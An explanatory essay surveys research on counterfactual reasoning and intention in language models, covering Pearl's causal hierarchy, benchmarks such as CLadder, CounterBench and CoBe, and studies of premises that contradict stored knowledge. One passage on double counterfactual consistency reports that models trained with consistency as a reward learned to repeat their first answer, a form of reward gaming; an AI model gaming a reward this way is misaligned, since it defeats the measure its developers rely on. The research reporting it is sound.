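# Counterfactual reasoning and intention in language models: what they can do and what they lack

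## Counterfactuals, goals and intentions: the ideas the evidence depends on

Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a patient would have recovered without a drug. An intention is a commitment to an outcome that guides what someone does. The two are connected because choosing what to do involves comparing what would follow from each option. Researchers now test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for both, and for whether they keep to a goal over time. The results are hard to interpret without some idea of how these systems work and what the terms mean.

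### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 steps.

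The first stage of training, pre-training, has the same format. The blog post *next token prediction is a misleading term* illustrates it with the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", which yields a series of pairs. "The" is paired with "cat" as the right continuation, "The cat" with "sat", and so on. For each pair, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. It does this trillions of times. Predicting some continuations requires only grammar, but completing "Nine plus nine makes" requires either arithmetic or a memory of the sum.

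Pre-training produces a model that continues text convincingly, and developers use post-training to turn it into a useful assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the usual methods. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Each score usually applies to the whole answer rather than to each next token.

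Reinforcement learning of this kind has also produced reasoning models, which write out a long series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Every token goes back into the network as input, so later steps can build on earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and gave a strained explanation. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean.

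An agent is a language model run in a loop. Software gives the model a written goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a file for notes. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next action. This matters for questions about goals because a task of several hundred actions gives the model far more opportunity to keep or lose a goal than a single short answer does.

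### What "it only predicts the next word" leaves open

People often infer from all this that a language model cannot really reason or plan. The inference is weaker than it looks. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, start from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of any sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

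The rule holds for all text, including text whose writer planned the ending before writing the first word. A good enough next-token predictor would therefore reproduce that text too, including the effects of the plan. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves the stronger result that, for any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a set of training data from which even a linear next-token predictor, one of the simplest kinds, learns to approximate that function. The data must spell out the intermediate steps. The theorem guarantees that such data exist, but it doesn't show whether text on the internet resembles them.

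So the format doesn't limit what a model can do in principle, but it may in practice. A common worry is that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has a more than 86% chance of containing a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that the model may still have learned a good plan, and that a procedure for checking and backtracking might recover it. They worry more about training. They built a puzzle in which several paths lead away from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. During training the model sees the correct path up to each step, so after the first step it can just look up which point comes next. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and the models never learned to take it. Two different network designs failed even on new puzzles of the same kind they had trained on, although training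 the model to predict several tokens at once fixed the problem in some settings. This shows a limit of one way of training, which is a much narrower claim than that next-token predictors cannot plan.

Philosophers have disputed the claim that language models only predict the next token. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that post-training gives a language model new functions, such as answering questions, just as Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to adapt it for play. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares training with evolution. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Likewise, describing the pressure that shaped a network does not describe the calculations inside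 it.

Both arguments rebut a bad reason for denying that language models have an ability, but I don't think either shows that they have it, and neither needs to.

### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, includes an example about aspirin and headaches that can illustrate all three.

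Questions of association are about what usually goes with what. For example, people who have taken aspirin today probably do tend to have headaches, since a headache is the usual reason for taking it. Questions of intervention are about what happens when someone acts, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin now. Counterfactual questions are about how a particular case that has already happened would have turned out had one thing been different. If I took an aspirin and my headache went away, I could ask whether it would have gone away without the aspirin.

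In Pearl's notation, P(y | x) is the probability of y when we observe x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when we intervene to make x happen. The counterfactual P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have occurred if x had, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

The answers can differ sharply. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) describe an invented population in which a quarter of people are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients show.

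| Level | Question about the drug | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share survives among those who took it, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone had to take it, and if nobody could? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of the untreated patients who died, what share would have lived with the drug? | About 2% |

The drug looks excellent in the records because it mostly went to people it suits. Giving it to everyone would lead to more deaths. It would have saved almost none of the untreated patients who died, which the other two rows don't show.

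Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that data from one level almost never determine the answers to questions at a higher level. Records of past sales do not show what doubling the price would do, and no experiment can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who took it. Answering a counterfactual question requires some model of the mechanisms involved and an inference about the background facts of the particular case.

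A language model learns from patterns in text, but it may still get beyond the level of association, because text includes reports of experiments, explanations of how machines work and many arguments about what would have happened otherwise. A question put to the model can also state the mechanism outright. The theorem rules out getting causal answers from purely observational data without further assumptions, and a language model is not quite in that position.

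Small changes of wording can move a question from one level to another. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) uses a standard example from philosophy. "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is true because Kennedy certainly died of a shooting. "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived" is true if Oswald was acting alone. In the first case, we hold the death fixed and revise our account of what caused it. In the second, we hold events fixed up to the shot, remove the shot, and work out what would have followed.

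### Goals, plans and intentions

A goal is an outcome that someone acts to bring about, and a plan is a series of steps that should lead there. An intention adds a commitment to act. If Anna wants to see her sister in another city and has worked out a route by train, she has a goal and a plan. She forms an intention when she settles on going this Saturday. She then turns down other invitations, sets an alarm, and looks for a bus if the train is cancelled. Plans often exist without intentions. For example, an office may have an evacuation plan that nobody intends to carry out today.

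Language models will write a plan for almost anything on request, so the text of a plan is no evidence that the model is committed to following it. Philosophers, including Michael Bratman, have developed detailed accounts of what such a commitment consists in, and they disagree about whether a language model could have one.

Planning depends on the causal questions above. To choose between the train and the car, Anna has to predict what would happen if she took each one, even though she will take only one of them. Both are predictions about interventions. If she takes the car, arrives late and wonders whether the train would have been quicker, she is asking a counterfactual question.

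Explaining why someone acted also largely means saying what they would have done had things been different. Suppose two neighbours walk to the station at eight every morning, one to catch a train and the other for exercise. On an ordinary day, an observer couldn't tell which neighbour had which reason. During a rail strike, the commuter stays at home while the other neighbour walks as usual. Experimenters can therefore test an explanation of an action by changing the circumstances and observing what happens.

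A system can still have one of these abilities without the other. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without considering any alternatives, and a system could answer what-if questions about other people perfectly without having any goals of its own. Scoring well on tests of counterfactual reasoning is therefore not evidence of intentions.

### Three cautions

A language model may answer correctly from memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as reproducing a previously seen sequence almost exactly, an ability that usually fails when the wording changes much. The risk is greatest when the test questions are in the training data, which is known as contamination. One remedy is to alter familiar problems. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), language models did substantially worse on altered versions of familiar tasks, though mostly still better than chance.

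In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the answer is that Friday is the horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and there is nothing to solve. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while 100 human participants averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. The better a model had memorized a riddle's text, the more often it solved the original and the more often it failed the altered version.

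Memory can also help models in ways other than reciting facts. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about 100 Wikipedia passages, before and after replacing the real names, numbers and dates with invented ones that kept the logic intact. All nine did worse on the reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, and the largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were rarely the real-world facts, so the models were not simply reciting what they remembered. Unfamiliar material seems to be harder for models in general, since OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B dropped 7 points on the reasoning questions and the same amount on questions that only required finding a fact in the passage.

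A wrong answer may reflect too little effort rather than too little ability. How much effort a language model can make depends a good deal on whether the set-up allows a chain of thought. Fascendini and colleagues ran their models without extended reasoning and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Their result is therefore good evidence of what the models do by default, but much weaker evidence of what they could do with time to work. Even under those conditions, one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually noticed that the trick had been removed. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through a long task may have been unable to finish or may just have stopped trying.

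Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some piece of information out of a network's internal activity. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a probe can tell, at the start of a line of verse, which word will end it. The opening words of the poem might make the rhyme easy to guess and leave traces in the network that the probe can pick up, even if those traces play no part in choosing the word. The probe has found only an association. A barometer also predicts rain, but turning its needle by hand does not change the weather. To find out whether the activity matters, researchers have to intervene by changing it and seeing whether the model writes a different line.

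## Counterfactual questions with exact answers

A counterfactual question has an exact answer when the asker supplies enough causal information to calculate one. In several tests based on this principle, researchers invent a small world, describe it to a language model, and grade the model's answer against one calculated by a program. The calculation has three steps, and some of the tests omit the hardest one.

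### The three-step calculation

Pearl's method starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that say how each variable depends on its causes and on background factors that nobody has measured. Suppose X is the number of hours of tutoring a student gets each week, Y is the number of marks the student gains by the end of term, and U stands for everything else that matters, such as a gift for the subject. U averages 0 across all students, and the equation is:

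Y = 2X + U

Dana had one hour of tutoring a week and gained 5 marks. To find out how many she would have gained with three hours:

1. Infer the background factors from what happened. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, Dana's U is 3.
2. Change the variable. Set X to 3, and leave U and the equation as they are.
3. Recompute. Y = 2 × 3 + 3 = 9.

Pearl calls these steps abduction, action and prediction. If we gave three hours of tutoring to a student we knew nothing about, we would expect a gain of 2 × 3 + 0 = 6 marks on average. This answers a question about intervention, which skips abduction. The answer for Dana is higher because she gained more than tutoring alone would explain. A classmate who also had one hour but gained only 1 mark has a U of −1, and would have gained 5 marks with three hours.

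Often the observation fits several values of U. The first step then gives a probability for each value, and the other two steps have to cover all of them. If e is what we observed, the probability that Y would have been y had X been x is:

P(Yₓ = y | e) = the sum of P(u | e) over every u for which the changed model gives Y = y

The result depends heavily on the equation. If each hour of tutoring really added 3 marks, Dana's U would be 2 and the answer would be 11. Her record fits both equations equally well. Test designers avoid this difficulty by telling the language model how the invented world works. This lets them mark answers exactly, but it also means the model doesn't have to work out those rules itself.

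### CLadder: high scores that are hard to interpret

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, the most widely used test of this kind, in 2023. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes how it works. Each item starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which every variable is true or false. A program calculates the answer to a question about the graph, then uses a template to turn the problem into ordinary English. The language model has to answer yes or no.

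The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. Vamosi (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, counts 10,112 of them, including 3,792 counterfactual ones. In one question, talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. The task is to decide whether talent affects effort. The right answer is no, because students with less talent needed more effort to get in, so the two are negatively correlated among admitted students even though neither influences the other.

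To stop models from relying on facts learned in training, some versions of the questions use unlikely causes, such as ear shape affecting tar in the lungs. Others use made-up words, as in "zory affects gwet". The unlikely causes add a separate difficulty because they contradict those facts, which made-up words do not.

In 2023, GPT-4 answered 70.4% of all questions and 62.1% of counterfactual questions correctly, using a chain-of-thought prompt written for the test. Guessing would give about 50%. In 2025, Vamosi ran two small reasoning models on the full set. Qwen3-32B scored 84.2% overall and 71.5% on counterfactuals, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0% and 67.9%. When the two models criticized each other's answers for up to four rounds, both reached about 80% on the counterfactual questions.

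Scores have risen further since. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the CLadder program to generate 9,866 new questions and found that current reasoning models regularly get more than 90% of such questions right. The researchers don't think this demonstrates causal reasoning.

Their main reason is that the program's questions contain clues to their answers. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment give the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then the probability with it, and ask whether the treatment would increase the outcome. Comparing those two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time. This works even when a question gives as many as seven probabilities. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical method combining many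 decision trees, on surface features of the questions, and it reached 87% without causal reasoning.

Language models can pick up the same clues. Four open models that had probably never seen CLadder scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 examples, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they all scored above 94%, even though the largest was about ten times the size of the smallest. CLadder questions have been online since 2023 and many people have copied them, so newer commercial models may well have trained on some. A model can't have memorized the answers to newly generated questions, but it may still have learned the recipe. Using made-up words for the variables doesn't prevent this, because the recipe stays the same.

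Clarke and colleagues also deleted the description of the causal graph, without which most of the questions have no definite answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Since a model can do well on CLadder without the graph, a score above 90% doesn't show whether it used causal reasoning. The models may still use the graph when they have it, because comparing the two probabilities is a sensible guess when the graph is missing.

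### CounterBench: near-chance scores and a written procedure

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) focuses on counterfactuals and leaves out the probabilities. Its 1,000 questions describe chains of five to nine events with made-up names such as Kelp and Ziklo. In a simple question, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to Y, and the model must answer "Would Y occur if not X instead of X?" Harder versions change two events at once, change a second event within an already changed scenario, or add an observation that has to stay fixed. The answers are split evenly between yes and no. The published version has 1,200 questions, including a new type in which a common cause influences the changed event and the outcome.

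Chen and colleagues tested models released before reasoning models were common, and most of them did no better than chance when given only the question. The table gives accuracy on the 1,200 questions for five of these models. The middle column shows results with the chain-of-thought prompt from CLadder, and the last shows results with CoIn, a procedure Chen and colleagues designed.

| Model | Question alone | CLadder's prompt | CoIn |
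|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6% | 49.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6% | 59.0% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 71.0% | 89.9% |

CoIn is a set of written instructions and doesn't change the model's weights. The model first lists the causal links and the known facts, then infers what must have been true for those facts to hold. Next, it makes the counterfactual change and works out the consequences one event at a time, settling each event's causes before the event itself. Finally, it checks every event against its causes. Chen and colleagues focused the procedure on working out the consequences because they had found that 86% of errors under CLadder's prompt came from that step, and only 12% from misreading the causal links.

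GPT-4o therefore went from guessing level to almost 90% with the same weights. The low scores measured what these models did by default, and several of them could do far better. However, because the instructions supplied the method, the improvement showed only that a model could follow a counterfactual procedure, not that it would have found the procedure by itself. GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't follow it.

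A model can score 50% without guessing, by giving the same answer to every question when half the correct answers are yes. GPT-4o mini did this in four of the five categories. The wording may be one reason for this kind of result. The simple questions have a definite answer only if the reader assumes that Y never happens without X, which "X causes Y" doesn't normally imply.

More recently, Clarke and colleagues report that models with high scores on CLadder do no better than chance on CounterBench, even though the two tests are similar in design and phrasing. They take this as further evidence that the models use shortcuts on CLadder. The result is evidence that the high scores don't carry over, but we would need to analyze the wrong answers to tell whether the models cannot do the reasoning or are making different assumptions about what "causes" means.

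### Making the first step necessary

In both versions of CounterBench, the question gives the links and the change, so the model can usually work forward to the answer. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that tests like this measure reasoning about interventions rather than counterfactuals, because there is no background factor to infer. The equivalent in the tutoring example would be telling the model that Dana's U is 3.

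They wrote their own test in code, where hiding a background factor is easy. One of their programs takes an input x and draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

If the input was 10 and the program returned −5, then r − 10 = −5, so r must have been 5. If the input had been 20 in that same run, the program would have returned 5 × 20 = 100. Someone who ignored the original output would know only that the result was one of seven numbers between 22 and 160. Vashishtha and colleagues create a matching question about intervention by keeping the program and revealing r. Any drop in accuracy from the intervention question to the counterfactual one must then come from having to work out r.

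Accuracy fell by 25% to 40% for strong models of the time, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The next table shows how often three models gave exactly the right answer to the counterfactual questions.

| Type of program | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with simple conditions | 25.6% | 60.6% | 76.2% |
| Longer, with nested conditions | 32.9% | 59.0% | 90.2% |
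| Three hidden numbers | 41.7% | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| With "while" loops | 4.4% | 46.9% | 74.4% |

Some of the programs return only a remainder after division, so several hidden numbers can fit the same output, and the model has to list all of them to be exactly right. On the short programs, o4-mini scored 91.1% on a measure that gives credit for part of the list and 76.2% when the full list was required. In many cases it had apparently found some of the possibilities and missed others. Missing some possibilities is still a mistake at the first step, but it is less serious than failing to use the observation at all.

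Vashishtha and colleagues also read the models' reasoning. Some models assumed a value for the hidden number because the problem looked too complicated, which is an error. Others tried every possible value. The study counts this as a failure too, although it is a good way to solve a problem with seven possible values and becomes impractical only when there are many values or the program is long. The ratings of how well models planned their solutions, which o4-mini assigned, partly reflect the study's preference for other methods.

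All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The training experiments may be less dated. The researchers trained small Qwen models only on programs with simple conditions, either to imitate a stronger model's written solutions or to work out their own, with a reward for each exactly right answer. Both methods improved scores on new programs of the same type, where the model with 7 billion weights rose from 13.9% to 59.0% with imitation and to 67.8% with rewards. On programs with three hidden numbers, it rose from 17.9% to 23.3% with imitation and to 36.3% with rewards.

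Training with rewards also improved the models' answers to English word problems with a hidden cost or quantity, while imitation did not help. The models had learned something from code that they could use elsewhere. But even after training with rewards, the 7-billion-weight model got only 8.1% of programs with loops right. Its plans for the harder programs were mostly sound, but it often made mistakes in the arithmetic.

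### Which part goes wrong?

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divided the task differently. They took 11 existing collections of questions, covering text, images, mathematics and code, and asked seven models to do four things:

- identify the relevant variables, including the cause, the outcome and any variable in between
- draw the causal graph that connects them
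- say what the what-if question changes
- work out the new values of the in-between variable and the outcome

At each stage the researchers gave the model the correct results of the earlier stages, so that a mistake in one stage couldn't cause mistakes in later ones. They scored most stages by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of all the right answers that it found.

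The models drew the graph well, mostly scoring above 90%, and were also good at spotting the change. They did worse at the final stage, working out the outcome, even though they were given the correct graph. GPT-5's scores at this stage ranged from 88.0% on everyday what-if questions to 69.4% on a set of programming problems. For the much smaller Llama 4 Scout, the range was 63.5% to 39.2%. When drawing the graph, the models had the most trouble with in-between variables, because these are often missing from the text. For example, if tutoring raises marks partly because tutored students study more, the reader may have to infer the extra studying.

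The researchers told the model which variable was the cause, which was the outcome and which lay in between, so the high scores for drawing graphs don't show that models can discover causal relationships on their own. Every graph followed the same basic pattern, and Yang and colleagues say that filling it in mostly means applying rules.

The last stage also leaves out part of Pearl's calculation. In one example, a student from a low-income family has no tutor, studies for five hours a week and scores 78. With a tutor, the student would study for nine hours and score 85. The formula calculates both new numbers from the tutoring and the family's income. It has no term for anything else about the student, so the original score of 78 does not affect the answer. The study shows that models have trouble following a change through to its consequences, which agrees with the 86% figure from CounterBench.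 It provides little evidence about whether they can infer hidden background factors, the step that Vashishtha and colleagues isolated.

### Checking answers without a standard solution

Writing counterfactual questions with reliable answers is slow. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a check that doesn't need those answers. The model solves a problem, changes something in it and solves it again, then reverses the change and solves it a third time. Its last answer should match its first. They call this double counterfactual consistency.

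For example, a shop sells 3 boxes of 4 apples each, or 12 apples in total. If it had sold 5 boxes, it would have sold 20. Changing the 5 back to 3 should give 12 again. A model can pass this check with a wrong first answer if it gives the same wrong answer at the end. The researchers consider this an advantage because they want to measure how well a model handles changes separately from how often it is right.

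Lin and colleagues tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On school mathematics problems, most models were right more often than they were consistent. On questions about short computer programs, they were generally consistent more often than they were right. The researchers suggest that the models had memorized many of the mathematics problems, which would help with the original question but not with making and reversing a change. That may be right, but a small model can also fail at the extra tasks of inventing a suitable change and undoing it. In some of the failures the researchers examined, the model solved the original problem correctly but reversed the change incorrectly.

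A model can pass the check even if it gets the middle question wrong. If it answered 25 instead of 20, it could still return to 12, because the restored problem contains everything it needs. In the standard version of the test, the model can also see its first answer and repeat it. When the researchers used consistency as a reward in training, models could learn to do this, and training had to stop early to prevent it.

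The check was more useful as a filter. The researchers had the models try again until their first and last answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This raised accuracy on altered mathematics problems for most of the models, but the results on altered programming problems were mixed.

A test with a standard solution can still mark correct answers wrong if it accepts only one way of writing them. For example, the interventional probability P(recovery | do(drug)) equals the observational probability P(recovery | drug) if nothing influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. If one of these is the standard solution, a marking program that compares the text of the formulas will mark the other wrong.

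*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether one formula follows from the other, using the ordinary laws of probability and Pearl's three rules. When the causal graph meets the right conditions, these rules let the program drop an irrelevant observation, replace an intervention with an observation, or drop an intervention that has no effect. The program tries the permitted steps one after another until it reaches the standard formula or runs out of steps to try.

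He and colleagues used it to mark formulas that four small models wrote for CLadder questions. Measured accuracy rose from 58% to 94% for Mistral-7B and from 57% to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B. The two instruction-trained models gained only 2 and 4 points, since they already tended to write their formulas in the expected form. Having another language model compare the formulas was unreliable. GPT-4o marked 66% of the instruction-trained Llama's formulas as correct, when 90% were.

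Some tests that found poor causal reasoning were therefore partly measuring notation. The correction applies only to tests that ask for a formula, so it doesn't change yes-or-no scores like those from CounterBench. The program's formulas can express observations and interventions but not counterfactuals, so it can't check the step from Dana's actual marks to the marks she would have had.

### When the model has to find the structure

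In all the tests so far, the model gets a description of the causal links, a program that contains them, or at least a problem with clear rules. People who ask what would have happened rarely provide any of these. For example, a patient may describe a treatment and a recovery and leave the listener to judge whether the treatment caused the recovery.

The CoBe test from Raghavan and colleagues comes closer to this situation and is still marked fairly strictly. It has 2,377 very short stories, and the model must rewrite each one as it would have gone if one thing had been different. In one story, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. The model has to rewrite the story as if he had listened to music. The clouds should stay, because music doesn't affect the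 weather, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sky was clear.

For each story, the researchers list which events should change and which should not, and a rewritten story counts as correct only if it meets every requirement. GPT-5.4-Pro succeeded 55.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%. Nobody could get half of these stories right by guessing, so these scores are well above chance, unlike the similar scores on CounterBench. The most common mistake was changing something that the altered event could not have affected. Longer answers about the real world are even harder to mark. On those, the best model in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5, received 64.62 points.

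In another CoBe story, a surgeon sees a broken thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation. When asked what would have happened if he had recommended physiotherapy, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the scan so that the bone was intact. This is the wrong answer to the counterfactual question, because his recommendation can't have changed the scan, but it is reasonable as fiction, since it explains why a surgeon would recommend physiotherapy. Raghavan and colleagues tried three phrasings and found little difference between them, but all three asked the model to rewrite the text. The scores may therefore include some cases where the model understood the causes but preferred a more plausible story.

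## When the premise contradicts what the model knows

Many of the tests with exact answers use made-up names so that a model's knowledge of the world can't interfere. Everyday what-if questions are about familiar things, so to answer one, a model has to set aside a fact it learned in training and combine the rest of what it knows with the premise.

### One fact changed, the rest kept

Suppose Paris were in Japan. What currency would a visitor use to buy a ticket for the Eiffel Tower? The answer is yen, and it depends on three facts:

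- the Eiffel Tower is in Paris (from memory)
- Paris is in Japan (from the question)
- Japan uses the yen (from memory)

A model that ignores the premise will answer "euros". A model that ignores its stored knowledge can't work out the answer, because the question doesn't include the tower's location or Japan's currency. It may still answer "yen" just because the question mentions Japan. A second question can detect this by asking what visitors to the Eiffel Tower would pay in if New York were in Japan, since the correct answer is still euros.

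In both questions, we are meant to change as little as possible. We therefore ignore the fact that Gustave Eiffel might never have built a tower in Paris if the city had always been in Japan.

Lin and colleagues trace the difficulty to training on factual data. Training text includes some counterfactuals, but sentences that place Paris in France must far outnumber those that place it anywhere else.

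### Premises that help, contradict or don't matter

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this with questions about chains of causes. In each question, the model must assume that one event causes another, then answer yes or no to whether some event causes a further one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They tested GPT-4o with and without a chain of thought, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on 160 examples with the reasoning written out.

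| What the premise does | Example | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known fact | Rain causes flooding. Does rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds a new fact | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts a known fact | Rain makes deserts expand. Does rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
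| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain lead to flooding? | High, with GPT-5 almost perfect | Higher than before |

The models could use their knowledge and ignore irrelevant premises, but did little better than chance when a premise contradicted that knowledge. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, except that fine-tuning made it worse at questions with irrelevant premises.

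Some of the errors may come from the questions themselves. The expected answer to the cactus question is yes, since a larger desert has room for more cacti. But a careful reader could object that heavy rain rots cacti, and the premise doesn't rule this out. The researchers asked whether one event "logically" causes the other, which is vague, and they used a language model to generate the chains of events. They didn't give the questions to people to check how many of the questions have an answer that everyone accepts, so GPT-5's score near 50% is weak evidence that it couldn't follow the premise.

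Yamin and colleagues suspect that post-training is partly the cause, because it rewards factual accuracy. To rule out this explanation, they trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts. The models learned all the individual facts and practised combining two of them until they could combine pairs they had not seen combined. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on what-if questions. The premise changed the first of the two facts in a third of the questions, changed the second in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest.

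The models soon learned the shortcut of repeating whatever item the premise named. This gives the right answer whenever the premise changes the second fact, as when Paris moves to Italy and the question is which country the Eiffel Tower is in. The models never did well on questions with an irrelevant premise, although these made up a third of the fine-tuning questions.

The researchers also fine-tuned a model to write out the intermediate steps of ordinary factual questions, and it reached 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning doesn't always do this kind of damage. When they mixed what-if questions into the training from the start, accuracy on even the weakest type of question approached 100%. A network of this design can therefore learn to override one fact selectively, but it learned this skill far better early in training than afterwards.

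Models can also follow a premise only partly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, a 2026 paper, tested eight models that take video as well as text. The researchers gave each model a measurement from a clip, such as the size of an object, and asked for another quantity. They then multiplied the given measurement by factors from 0.01 to 100. The answer should have changed in proportion, but for a typical model, a tenfold increase in the measurement multiplied the answer by only about five. The models followed the given scale least closely on ordinary internet footage and most closely on clips with the background removed, which is what we would expect if familiar surroundings pull the answer towards realistic sizes.

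### Valid arguments with false conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises are false. "All birds can fly, and pigs are birds, so pigs can fly" is valid. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested whether false conclusions make models worse at judging validity. They tested 11 models on six sets of reasoning problems, including their own, CounterLogic, and told the models to ignore whether the premises were true. Accuracy on valid arguments averaged 72% when the conclusion matched the facts and 58% when it contradicted them.

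One pair of questions shows the effect. The premises of the first are that if all vehicles are cars, then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. It follows that some vehicles are not cars, and a small DeepSeek reasoning model gave that answer. The researchers then swapped "cars" and "vehicles". By the same logic, some cars are not vehicles, but the model repeatedly answered that there were no such cars.

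The gap varied widely around its average of 14 points. It was 27 points on a set of simple syllogisms (arguments with two premises, like the one about pigs). On CounterLogic, where the researchers controlled the content most carefully, the average gap calculated from the published scores was only about 4 points, although it reached 32 points for arguments by elimination ("either A or B, and not A, so B"). For four of the six collections, the researchers had to ask language models which conclusions were true. In one of these, conflicting problems outnumbered the others by about 15 to 1. The two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty for reasons other than the conflict. Tighidet and colleagues avoid this weakness by keeping the structure of each document and question fixed.

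Asking one extra question halved the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Before giving the model the argument, the researchers asked whether the conclusion was factually correct. In a second message, they asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The table shows accuracy on valid syllogisms.

| Model | True conclusion | False conclusion | False conclusion, with extra question |
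|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 42.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.5% | 49.3% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 91.7% | 76.1% |
| o3-mini | 89.7% | 89.7% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.8% |

GPT-4o's result is strong evidence that it already had the logical ability, since the extra question doesn't help with logic. The researchers think answering the question helps a model keep what it believes apart from what follows logically. It may also clarify the task, because someone who has just said whether a statement is true will probably take the next question to be about something else. The benefit disappeared when the researchers put both questions in a single message, which neither explanation obviously predicts.

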